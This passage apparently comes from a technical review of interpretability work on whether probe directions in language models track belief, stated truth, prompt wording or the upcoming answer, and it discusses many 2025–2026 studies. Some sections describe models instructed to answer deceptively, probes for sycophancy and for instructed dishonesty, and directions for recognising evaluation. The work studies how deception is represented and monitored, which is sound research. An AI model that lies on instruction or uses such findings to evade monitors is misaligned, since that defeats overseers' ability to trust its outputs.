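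For the pictures, the two calculations nearly agree. The averages imply an E3 of 0.62 and an E4 of 0.38, against reported values of 0.63 and 0.42. That makes sense if entailed conclusions start near 0.50 when the model has no picture. Here a denied premise does raise the conclusion, by more than half as much as an affirmed one. This looks like marginal belief, though it may also be reasonable to treat a rejected description as partly informative. If "Four children are playing in some water" is incorrect because there are only three children, it is still true that the children are wet.

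The probe trained on SNLI's conclusions without their premises did worse. It scored entailed conclusions 0.75 after a denied premise and 0.67 after an affirmed one, the reverse of the expected order, and it also reversed the order for contradicted conclusions. Schouten and colleagues suspect that it had partly learned statistical quirks in the wording of the conclusions, since some conclusions reveal their label even without the premise.

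Irrelevant premises also had large effects. For probes trained without premises, E1 and E2 were close to 1, so random letters moved the conclusion about as much as a relevant premise did. Training with premises roughly halved both scores. The problem persisted in a larger model, Llama 2 13B, where the most accurate logistic regression probe trained on science questions without premises had an E1 of 1.80 and an E2 of 1.45. Scores for probes trained without premises are high partly because they are divided by the effect of a relevant premise, which is smaller for these probes. Schouten and colleagues still conclude that the models show only limited coherence, which weakens the case for calling the probes' outputs beliefs.

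The probes didn't isolate a pure prior either. Even those trained without premises responded to premises at test time, and no layer had a probe that was both accurate and insensitive to them. But each probe finds only one direction in its layer, so a pure prior could exist elsewhere in the hidden state.

Instruction tuning seems to make models more inclined to accept the label. In the later layers of OLMo 7B, E4 was larger relative to E3 in the tuned version than in the base version. Schouten and colleagues link this to the aim of instruction tuning, which rewards a model for taking the text it receives at face value. The comparison covers only one pair of models and uses probes trained without premises.

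### Moving the premise instead of relabelling it

Relabelling a premise changes the prompt, so Schouten and colleagues tested whether the directions play a causal role by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the premise's hidden states. They ran Llama 2 13B on science questions with affirmed premises. In layers 8 to 14, they shifted the states at the word "correct" and at the full stop after it towards "false", along a direction from the probes trained with premises. Every shift was as long as the mean difference. They then scored the conclusion along the same direction.

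Entailed conclusions became less probable and contradicted ones more probable. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points for entailed conclusions. The CCR and mean-difference directions had larger effects than the logistic regression direction, although logistic regression classified best.

For comparison, relabelling the premises as false in the prompt lowered the layer-17 mean-difference probe's score for entailed conclusions from 0.86 to 0.58. The intervention therefore reproduced perhaps a third of that effect. The rest may pass through other directions, layers or positions, or a stronger intervention might have recovered more of it.

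Entailed and contradicted conclusions moved in opposite directions, so the shift must have interacted with how the premise bears on the answer. If attention had only copied the shifted vector from the premise to the verdict, both groups would have moved the same way, and subtracting one verdict from the other would have removed most of the effect. This is good evidence that the premise's position along the direction influences the conclusion's position. It is weaker evidence about behaviour, because the outcome was a probe score and not the model's answer.

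### How added context turns and stretches a truth vector

Training a probe with premises gives a different truth direction from training it without them. *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measures how far context moves a truth direction in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The statements came from fact-checks, film plots, corporate lobbying and general knowledge questions, each with a relevant passage as context.

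For each statement, one prompt told the model to support it and another told it to refute it. Adarsh and colleagues took the hidden state at the last prompt token and subtracted the state for the factually wrong response from the state for the right one. Doing this with and without the passage gave two truth vectors, $v_c$ and $v_{nc}$, which they compared by angle and by squared length:

$$\theta = \arccos\frac{v_c \cdot v_{nc}}{\lVert v_c\rVert\,\lVert v_{nc}\rVert}, \qquad r = \frac{\lVert v_c\rVert^2}{\lVert v_{nc}\rVert^2}$$

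The angle started near 90 degrees in the early layers of every model. It began to fall around layer 9 in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B and reached its minimum near layer 15. In Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B, it stayed high until layers 14 to 16 and reached its minimum between layers 20 and 25. After that it mostly levelled off. The early right angles are expected, since two unrelated vectors with 4,096 entries are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular.

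A passage that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector further than one that agreed with it. With contradicting passages, the angle also rose again in the late layers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The effect on length varied more, as these values of $r$ in the final layer illustrate:

| Context | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral Nemo 12B | Qwen3 4B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with learned knowledge | 1.34 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
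| Contradicts learned knowledge | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.26 |
| Geographical fact-checks | 1.18 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| Political fact-checks | 1.01 | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.15 |

Because $r$ compares squared lengths, the largest value, 1.34, corresponds to a vector about 16% longer. The increases were greater in the middle layers.

Adarsh and colleagues also replaced the passages with five kinds of irrelevant text, from random letters to passages belonging to other statements. In the final layer of Llama, contradicting passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did. Agreeing passages turned it between 2 degrees further and 10 degrees less than irrelevant text did, so relevance alone doesn't produce a larger turn. In the two smaller models, relevant and irrelevant text differed mainly in their effect on the vector's length. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that these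 models' smaller hidden states leave less room for separate directions, but the four models also differ in training and architecture.

These measurements help explain why a probe trained without premises responds weakly to premises. It captures only the component of the new truth vector along the old one, $\lVert v_c\rVert\cos\theta$. If context turned the vector by 60 degrees and increased its squared length by 20%, the probe would capture $\sqrt{1.2} \times 0.5$, or about 55%, of the original separation.

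The comparison with labelled premises has limits. The two prompts used to compute each truth vector differ in the instructed answer, not in the stated truth of a premise, so the vector also contains the difference between two planned responses. Adarsh and colleagues kept only statements for which the model followed all four instructions. With agreeing passages, Llama followed both instructions for just 41% of the statements, and the excluded statements might have given different results.

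### Why a false context could lower confidence in the next fact

A premise can affect a later statement even without a logical connection between them. Ravfogel and colleagues propose that truth directions arise because false statements tend to occur together, which they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. If so, a model that detects a false statement should become less confident in the usual answer to the next question.

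In their artificial sequences of subject, attribute, subject, attribute, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo", both attributes are correct with probability $\rho$ and random otherwise. A model that has memorised the correct pairs can still predict the last token better if it knows which case applies. With a very large number of possible attributes, the average saving in prediction loss approaches

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

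This is one full bit when half the sequences are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The simplest version of their model has one layer, whose attention averages over all positions so far. Training gives it a matrix $W$ that does two things. For a subject, $W$ subtracts the subject's own vector $e$ and adds the output vector $u$ of the correct attribute. For an attribute, it adds the vector of the subject it belongs to and subtracts the attribute's own output vector. With all strengths set to 1,

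$$We_{\text{France}} = u_{\text{Paris}} - e_{\text{France}}, \qquad We_{\text{Paris}} = e_{\text{France}} - u_{\text{Paris}}, \qquad We_{\text{Rome}} = e_{\text{Italy}} - u_{\text{Rome}}$$

The terms for "France Paris" cancel completely. For "France Rome", four terms remain, which makes the hidden state longer.

At "Japan", the third position, the hidden state also contains $e_{\text{Japan}}$, a vector that marks the position, and a third of $We_{\text{Japan}} = u_{\text{Tokyo}} - e_{\text{Japan}}$. All these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Leaving out what $W$ does to the position vectors, the state has length 1.25 after "France Paris" and 1.41 after "France Rome". Normalisation then divides each state by its length:

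| After normalisation | "France Paris Japan" | "France Rome Japan" |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "Tokyo" | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Score for "Paris" | 0 | 0.24 |
| Component along the position vector | 0.80 | 0.71 |

After the true statement, "Tokyo" clearly scores highest. After the false one, it ties with "Paris", so the model is less confident. The last row shows that the truth direction comes from normalisation. The position vector is the same in both sequences, but normalisation shrinks it more when the hidden state has a larger norm. A threshold of 0.75 on that component separates true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, without normalisation, no linear classifier can separate the two cases at the first attribute in this model.

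They then trained a one-layer model with 512 subjects and let it learn its own attention and token vectors. The direction appeared even when 99% of the sequences were true, but never when all of them were. The model memorised the pairs within about 1,000 batches, but true and false sequences became linearly separable only after about 7,500. Around the same time, the probability of the memorised answer fell on false sequences, which suggests that the model was using the distinction.

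Ravfogel and colleagues tested the prediction in a real model, Llama 3 8B, using factual sentences about the languages people speak. Before completing a sentence, the model read either true or false sentences of the same kind. The correct answer was about 4.6 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. They also added the mean difference between true and false sentences, multiplied by 3, to every hidden state at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

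The drop after false sentences is consistent with the hypothesis, but it could have other causes. For example, the false sentences might have served as worked examples of a task in which the answer should be a wrong language. The steering result shows that the direction can influence the answer, but it doesn't show that the direction arose from co-occurrence during training.

Published checkpoints from throughout the training of Pythia 6.9B offer some evidence about the origin. Each test placed a factual statement after either true or false ones. The entropy gap is how much less certain the model's prediction was after false statements than after true ones.

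| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Entropy gap | Probe AUC for true or false context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

All three measures rose together for much of training, so the two phases were less distinct than in the small model. The separation in Pythia developed gradually over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalisation creates it. Co-occurrence may still lead models to learn a truth direction, but large models probably compute it differently.

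The hypothesis predicts that a prompt that labels a true premise "incorrect" will lower confidence in later facts, even unrelated ones, because the prompt contains a false claim. Conditional belief predicts no change for unrelated facts. Schouten and colleagues built prompts that could test this difference. In one, a question about light-years is followed by a denial of "Light is a kind of nonliving thing" and then a proposed answer. Their score for unrelated premises, E2, measures only the size of a change, so it can't show whether confidence fell.

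## Whether the difference reflects only the wording of the prompt

The average difference vector of a set of contrast pairs contains the terms $2u$, for what the prompt states about the premise, and $\ell_+ - \ell_-$, for the label word. Adding more premises can't separate these terms. According to the framing hypothesis, wording accounts for the whole vector. The direction would then encode the word "incorrect", or the grammar of the sentence around it, and would appear regardless of how the model evaluated the premise.

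Wording certainly has some effect on hidden states, so finding one doesn't confirm the hypothesis. Several tests could refute it.

| Test | If the direction encodes only wording | If it encodes stated truth |
|---|---|---|
| Same template, opposite statements about the premise | no separation, unless a label word differs | separation |
| New label words, such as "accurate" and "mistaken" | chance accuracy | the old direction still works |
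| New sentence templates | the direction changes or disappears | the old direction still works |
| "Not incorrect" | sides with "incorrect" | sides with "correct" |
| Comparison with a classifier that sees only the words | the probe does no better | the probe does better |

The prompts in a contrast pair share a template, so grammar can't explain a separation between them, but the label word can. Testing on new label words only partly addresses this, because a direction that detects any word of rejection would also transfer from "incorrect" to "mistaken". "Not incorrect" is a harder test because it contains a word of rejection but expresses acceptance. The result may depend on the layer, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seems to apply "not" only in its middle layers. The two-by-two design adds another test, because an interaction between label and fact requires the hidden state to combine the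 two.

### Word lists under matched templates

Schouten and colleagues found that a premise of random letters could shift a conclusion about as much as a relevant premise did, so a prompt's form alone can have a large effect. *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* reports that most of its first results disappeared when retested with the grammar held constant.

The experiments used Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, and read its hidden states with the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced this lens to estimate which words a middle-layer hidden state would lead a model to produce, either next or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, the lens takes the effect of a small change in the hidden state on the final-layer states at the same and later positions, and averages it over about a thousand texts:

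$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad q = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ contains the output vectors of all tokens, and $q$ gives each token a probability. The matrix $J_\ell$ converts middle-layer states into the coordinates of the output vectors. The lens needs no true/false labels, so it can't overfit the prompts under study.

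The study added up $q$ over a list of supporting words ("true", "correct"), a list of refuting words ("false", "myth") and a list of hedging words ("maybe", "unclear"), and took the base-10 logarithm of each sum. The lists left out "yes", "no" and "not", which had scored highly in every condition of a pilot. The readings came from the second-to-last token, one place before the decision token, and the statistics covered layers 22 to 30. There were 20 prompts of each kind:

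- **Conflicting evidence.** An authoritative source asserts a true fact and a weaker source denies it. The prompt ends with "Therefore, the claim that … is".
- **False belief.** The user states a common myth after "I believe", and the prompt ends with "Based on my belief, the answer to whether … is".
- **Plain fact.** The prompt asks for a fact, as in "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is".

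Three striking patterns appeared. The study then tested each against a control.

| First finding | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict raised the weight on refuting words by up to 4.7 orders of magnitude over plain facts. | same template, but the second source agrees | most of the rise remained |
| False beliefs produced more weight on hedging than on refuting words in all 20 prompts. | same template with true beliefs | no detectable difference in hedging at any layer |
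| The weight on refuting words fell towards the last layer, as if the model were suppressing a verdict. | let the model write 12 more tokens | it gave an explicit verdict in 17 of 20 cases |

Grammar explains the first two findings. An adjective of judgement naturally follows "the claim that … is", whatever the evidence, and "depends" fits well after "the answer to whether … is". The plain-fact prompt is naturally followed by a noun, so it gives a low baseline for both lists. The third finding seems to have come from where and how the lens was applied, since the supposedly suppressed verdict appeared in the text almost immediately.

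### Why a ratio survived the controls

One measure held up. Let $F$ and $T$ be the total weights on refuting and supporting words. Suppose the template multiplies them by $k_F$ and $k_T$, and the evidence contributes the remaining factors $f$ and $t$. The verdict balance is then

$$B = \log_{10} F - \log_{10} T = \log_{10}\frac{f}{t} + \log_{10}\frac{k_F}{k_T}$$

If the template makes all words of judgement a thousand times as probable, $k_F$ and $k_T$ are equal, so they cancel in the ratio and the last term is zero. A template might also raise the probability of "false" more than that of "true". The last term is then not zero, but it is the same for every prompt with that template, so it cancels when we subtract the balance of one such prompt from that of another.

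$B$ averaged between +1.4 and +1.7 in layers 22 to 26 with conflicting evidence, and about −1.6 in most of those layers with agreeing evidence. The gap was roughly three orders of magnitude from layer 23 to layer 26 and narrowed to 1.65 by layer 30. The sign of $B$ correctly classified 18 of the 20 conflicting prompts and 17 of the 20 agreeing ones. $B$ was higher for the conflicting version in 19 of the 20 matched pairs.

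Disagreement raised the weight on refuting words by only about one order of magnitude. The ratio of refuting to supporting weight rose by three orders of magnitude, so the weight on supporting words must have fallen by about two. Measuring only refuting words would have missed most of the effect.

The result shows that the readout does not depend on sentence grammar alone, but it does not rule out the label-word version of the framing hypothesis. The second source denies the claim in one prompt and confirms it in the other, so the two prompts still differ in a word that gives a verdict. That word could raise "false" in the readout by association. In the study that introduced the lens, mentioning a concept could bring it into the readout almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it. Qwen also often went on to call a true claim false when the last source had denied it, so $B$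 may have tracked the most recent verdict in the prompt.

The belief prompts avoid this problem, since neither version contains a verdict. At every layer, myths shifted $B$ towards refutation by 0.6 to 1.0 orders of magnitude compared with true beliefs. This effect is smaller, but it is better evidence that the model's own knowledge contributes. However, myths and true beliefs necessarily differ in their content words. All these results come from one small model with fixed sentence templates. The study made no interventions, so it can't show whether the weights influence the answer.

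Another test of the hypothesis is to keep the words fixed and change the model. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents that took thousands of false facts for granted. Each document followed a tag stating its fact, so the model learned to treat tagged statements as true. They used the Jacobian lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" surfaced in the middle layers.

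With a new false fact in the tag, the original model's reading rose well above its level with no fact, while the trained model's reading for the same text was no higher than for true facts. Models trained on a single false fact gave low readings for that fact and high ones for other false facts, which makes it less likely that training simply dampened the effect of every word for falsity. The wording of the prompt therefore doesn't determine the reading on its own. Adding label words to this design would show whether the same is true of a "correct"/"incorrect" difference vector.

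### How far a new template rotates the direction

A matched pair shows what happens within one template. Poulis and colleagues tested whether the direction stays the same in another. They compared a bare statement with a request to assess it:

> The city of Paris is in France.

> Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:

Separate probes for true and false statements, trained at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, showed that simple facts were linearly separable with either template, but the two directions were almost perpendicular. Differently worded requests, such as "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?", gave similar directions. If the two templates' directions differed only because regularised probes are unstable, the directions for these requests should have differed too.

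Control prompts help to locate the cause.

| Text around the statement | Similarity to the bare-statement direction |
|---|---|
| question before, "Answer:" after | very low for simple facts |
| question before, "Answer." after | about the same as with the colon |
| question before, nothing after | high |
| "Green table running bright." before, "Answer:" after | low in most layers, but higher than with a question |

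The question alone hardly rotated the direction, but a nonsense sentence followed by "Answer:" rotated it considerably. The cue to answer therefore seems to cause much of the rotation. It changes the last token from the statement's full stop, where no verdict is required yet, to a decision token. A direction fitted at a full stop may thus work poorly at the decision token, for reasons that have little to do with the statement's wording.

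Probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy sharply at some layers when the question was added to simple or negated facts. The losses were large and consistent for statements that required counting items, such as the cities on a list that are in Germany. Probes trained on arithmetic were more robust.

Other transfers are hard to explain by wording. At layer 25, a probe trained on bare one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored an average AUC of 0.96 on the three kinds of simple factual statement, and 1.0 when the prompts asked for an assessment. Sums and sentences about cities share almost no vocabulary, so the probe must rely on something more abstract than the words, at least for actual truth.

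Some changes of template do not change the direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a truth probe on plain text and applied it to statements in a chat format, which changed only the offset of the scores. Such a shift would not affect comparisons within a contrast pair, but it could cause a fixed threshold to misclassify single prompts.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured the effect of wording more systematically, though for directions meant to capture a different concept, whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. Noël wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and placed identical task texts inside each. Across ten models, directions fitted to separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995 when they came from the same pair of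 wordings, and directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37. Using the hidden state at the last token instead of the average over the prompt gave cosines of 0.98 for the same pair and 0.35 for different pairs.

Changing only the wording for ordinary use also changed how the direction's score related to model size. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the two ranged from +0.94 to −0.82.

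Adding more tasks can't solve this problem, since a single task already recovered the direction for its wording almost exactly. Adding wordings can. Suppose that directions from different templates have a cosine of $\rho$ with one another, and that what is peculiar to each template is unrelated to the rest. The average of $k$ such directions then has the following cosine with the component they share:

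$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/k}}$$

With $\rho = 0.375$, this is 0.61 for one template, 0.87 for five and 0.93 for ten. A study with one template would stay at 0.61 even with a thousand premises. For contrast pairs, the label words should vary along with the templates, or the shared component will include the effect of the word "incorrect". Noël's wordings differed by whole sentences, so smaller changes might rotate a stance direction less.

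### What the words alone can predict

A probe's accuracy means little if the text gives the label away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe with a floor, which is the score of a classifier trained on simple features of the input without a language model. For truth directions, these features were single words, pairs of words and strings of two to four characters. If the best possible score is 1, the share of the remaining room that a probe recovers is

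$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

Garg calculated floors for the datasets that Marks and Tegmark had used, measuring how accurately a classifier could label the statements from their wording alone. Within a single dataset, most floors were near the chance level of 50%. The floor was 46% for statements about cities, 53% for companies, and 65% for Spanish translations. The number comparisons were the exceptions, at 99% for "larger than" and 97% for "smaller than". A sentence that begins with a high number and continues "is larger than" is usually true, so a classifier can succeed by learning which number words tend to come first in true statements.

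Tests on a different dataset are more informative, because word cues from one may not help with another. These are the accuracies of the wording-only classifier and of the mean-difference probes for two LLaMA-2 models:

| Training data | Test data | Wording only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| number comparisons | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| cities, with and without "not" | negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
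| cities, without "not" | cities, with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "larger than" | "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

On the two transfers to translations, wording does not help predict whether a statement is true, but the probes still achieve between 92% and 98% of the possible improvement. This is strong evidence that truth directions do not reflect wording alone.

The other two transfers are less favourable. A classifier that learns which numbers make "larger than" true will get every "smaller than" sentence wrong, and the 13B probe got almost all of them wrong. It could have learned number words or a direction for "the first number is bigger". Neither is truth, and both would predict the wrong label in the new dataset. The 70B probe did better but was still close to chance. For cities, inserting "not" reversed the correct label without changing any other word, so the wording-only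 classifier scored below chance, and the 70B probe scored about the same. A direction can therefore look general on one transfer and fail on another, depending on which cues were available in the training data.

Spelling alone identifies every "incorrect" prompt, so an experimenter who applies Garg's method to contrast pairs has to train on one pair of label words and test on another. "Accurate" and "mistaken" would be a better test pair than "accurate" and "inaccurate", because "inaccurate" also begins with "in". Even so, a classifier based on spelling can't detect that "mistaken" and "incorrect" are related, whereas the model's starting vectors for the two words may already be similar. Conditional probing, an earlier method that Garg discusses, provides a stricter baseline for this purpose because it uses the model's own context-free word vectors.

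Wording explains much of the accuracy of some related probes. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained a text-only classifier to recognise answers that flatter or defer to the user. The classifier's AUC was 0.84 to 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.91 to 0.97 for Gemma-3-12B. Probes on the hidden states scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama and 0.01 to 0.03 higher for Gemma.

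*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) instead removed the content of the answer, testing probes that distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to deceive on inserted responses that asserted nothing. These responses could not be lies, but the probes still separated the two conditions, so they must have been detecting a trace of the instruction. A difference vector at the decision token could likewise contain a trace of the label, whether or not the model accepts that label.

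### Exchanging states between equivalent instructions

A direction that changes the answer when patched may still encode only the prompt's wording, because a representation of that wording can also influence the answer.

In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same multiple-choice questions, with the same options and answer key, in two framings. One told the model to reason step by step and pick out the correct options, and the other told it to pick out the wrong ones. Both prompts ended in an extra token that the models had never seen in training, and padding kept it at the same position. In the middle layers, the hidden states at this token formed two separate groups, one for each framing. When Gao and colleagues shuffled the framing labels, the separation mostly vanished.

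They then swapped the hidden states between the two prompts, in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B and 21 to 40 of GLM-4-9B, without changing the prompts themselves. The questions came from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and a set of Chinese medical exams.

| Model and questions | Accuracy when asked for correct options | Accuracy when asked for wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% |
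| Qwen, medical | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% |
| GLM, medical | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% |

Accuracy rose in all eight comparisons, by between 0.9 and 4.4 percentage points. The sets of questions answered correctly under the two framings also overlapped more. Each framing had two phrasings, and a question counted as correct only if both led to the right answer, so some of the gain in accuracy may reflect better agreement between phrasings. Replacing the states with zeros or random values disrupted the responses much more than exchanging them did. Exchanging the states at the last ordinary token of the prompt had little effect.

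No claim in these prompts changed from true to false, so the separate states can't reflect different stances towards a claim. They could reflect the words "Correct" and "Wrong", or the different lists the model was about to write. Gao and colleagues accept that the states may contain information other than framing. They chose these instructions partly because the Chinese and English versions in an earlier contrast had been easy to classify from the first layers to the last, probably because their vocabulary and grammar differed.

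The same ambiguity applies to interventions on contrast pairs. Patching the decision token transfers any trace of the label word along with any stance. If that trace makes the model more likely to repeat "incorrect" as its verdict, the patch will change the verdict even if the model has formed no stance on the premise. Adding the mean-difference direction has the same problem, because the direction contains $\ell_+ - \ell_-$. A causal effect therefore doesn't by itself rule out framing as the explanation.

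An intervention is more informative if its direction comes from prompts with different label words and the model has to answer in words that are not labels. It is more informative still if the wording and stance explanations predict opposite effects for some items. The premise-shifting experiment by Schouten and colleagues met this last condition, since entailed and contradicted conclusions moved in opposite directions. A stronger version would measure the model's answers instead of a probe's scores.

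## Whether the difference reflects the answer the model is about to give

At the decision token, the model is about to give its verdict. A model that treats a premise as false normally answers accordingly, so a direction for its assessment and a direction for its coming answer produce the same scores. The answer hypothesis is that the difference vector encodes only the answer. Low overlap between this vector and the output vectors for "correct" and "incorrect" in the middle layers doesn't refute the hypothesis.

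An instruction to answer falsely can separate the two. Suppose the label on a premise determines the verdict, and the experimenter runs the same contrast pair once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to give the opposite answer. One part of the difference vector stays the same and another reverses with the answer:

$$d_{\text{honest}} = d_{\text{kept}} + d_{\text{flipped}}, \qquad d_{\text{false}} = d_{\text{kept}} - d_{\text{flipped}}$$

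The kept part, $d_{\text{kept}}$, is therefore half the sum of the two difference vectors, and the flipped part, $d_{\text{flipped}}$, is half their difference. If $d_{\text{honest}}$ is (4, 0, 2) and $d_{\text{false}}$ is (2, 0, −4), the kept part is (3, 0, −1) and the flipped part is (1, 0, 3).

If the difference reflects only the answer the model is about to give, the part of it that is kept when the instruction changes should be zero apart from noise. A large kept part would be evidence against this hypothesis, but it wouldn't establish stance, because a trace of the word "incorrect" would also remain after the change. The calculation also assumes that the model follows the new instruction, which reverses the answer component. If that component shrinks to zero instead, the calculated kept part still contains half of the original component.

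### Honest, neutral and deceptive instructions

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked models to label statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" as "True" or "False". The neutral prompt simply requested an assessment. The honest prompt told the model to be truthful and assess the statement correctly, and the deceptive prompt told it to be dishonest and assess the statement incorrectly. These are the percentages of factually right answers from the two models whose hidden states they studied:

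| Model and statements | Honest | Neutral | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, affirmative | 97.1 | 97.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with "not" | 92.9 | 93.6 | 32.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, affirmative | 97.9 | 98.1 | 15.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with "not" | 95.4 | 95.8 | 44.4 |

The models often failed to follow instructions, especially for statements with "not". Mistral-7B, which was tested only on its answers, still labelled 92% of affirmative statements correctly when told to deceive. Experimenters therefore have to check that the instruction reversed the answers.

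Long and colleagues read the hidden state at the last position before the answer. For each layer and instruction, they used logistic regression and the method of Bürger and colleagues to train probes to predict the answer that the instruction called for. Accuracy on topics left out of training peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma under all three instructions. They conclude that the deceptive instruction leaves the factual signal intact and that later layers switch the output word.

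High accuracy under each instruction doesn't establish this. When the model must lie, the required answer is "False" for every true statement and "True" for every false one. A probe that detects truth with weights $\theta$ detects the required answer equally well with weights $-\theta$, and training can find either. A better test would fit a probe under the honest instruction and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one:

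| What the direction encodes | Agreement with the facts | Agreement with the required answer |
|---|---|---|
| the model's assessment | high | low |
| the coming answer | low | high |

Long and colleagues describe their result as a single middle-layer boundary that predicts the required answer under all three instructions. If one fixed boundary did that, it would be tracking the answer, but they infer the opposite.

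Their other analysis uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Long and colleagues averaged the feature values over many statements under each instruction. The honest and neutral averages had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in every layer. In Llama, the honest and deceptive averages diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, and the gap was largest at layer 16. In Gemma, the gap was largest at layer 21.

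This divergence probably doesn't reflect the planned answer either. If true and false statements are equally common, about half the answers are "True" under both instructions, so the answer largely cancels out of the averages. The remaining difference could reflect a general deceptive mode, or just the presence of words like "dishonest" in the instruction. In Llama, one feature at layer 16 was active almost only under the honest prompt, and another at layer 32 was active mainly under the deceptive prompt. Long and colleagues made no interventions, so we don't know whether these features affect the answer.

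### Directions that change with the model's role

Lampinen and colleagues tested two "factuality" directions in the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, keeping each direction fixed across different instructions. Readings along the first direction reversed when the model was told it was opposite day, but readings along the second, which was fitted on data that included opposite-day examples, did not.

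If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's score at a supplied answer $a$ ("Yes" or "No") to question $q$, before conversion to a probability, the margin over a set of questions is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

where $a_i^+$ is the factual answer and $a_i^-$ the other one. Suppose the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the wrong one −1. The question then adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −2 and 1, it subtracts 3. Lowering both scores equally changes nothing, which is useful because one of the conversations moved all answers somewhat towards the nonfactual end.

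Reading the hidden state at a supplied answer lets researchers score answers the model would never give. But the difference could still reflect the answer the model was about to give. The hidden state at "Yes" can draw on the previous position, where the model has already computed its own preference, so it could encode whether "Yes" matches that preference.

Comparing the direction with the model's own answers helps here. These are the percentages of questions that Gemma answered correctly in each context:

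| Questions about | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| general facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| the model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

In the chakras conversation, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Lampinen and colleagues replayed both conversations from existing scripts, as though Gemma had written them.

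On opposite day, Gemma's answers reversed but the refitted direction did not. A direction can therefore separate factuality from the answer, at least for an instruction that was part of its training. In the two conversations, the direction and the answers changed together. The margin became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, which Gemma now mostly answered wrongly, and stayed roughly the same for general facts, which it still answered correctly. This pattern is expected if the direction reflects the upcoming answer, but also if the model's assessment changed.

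Lampinen and colleagues favour a third account, in which the representations adapt to the role the model is playing. Several further experiments support it:

- **Two sides of an argument.** In a script where two copies of a model debate whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side being played.
- **Gemma's own replies.** Repeating the user's half of the consciousness conversation and letting Gemma answer for itself produced a similar reversal.
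- **Self-criticism.** They added an exchange to the chakras conversation in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakras questions recovered substantially but not completely.
- **Open fiction.** A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin. A story about a language model that shares Gemma's name and becomes conscious changed it more, but still much less than the conversations did.

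The quick swings make it unlikely that the model's stored knowledge changed. Whether playing a role rules out belief depends on what belief requires. The self-criticism also unexpectedly lowered the margin for general facts, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. So the direction isn't just a copy of the final choice, but it could reflect the model's confidence in that choice.

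Larger models changed more. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, perhaps because it makes less use of a long context. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues couldn't test Qwen on the consciousness conversation because it answered only 52.2% of those questions correctly even without any context.

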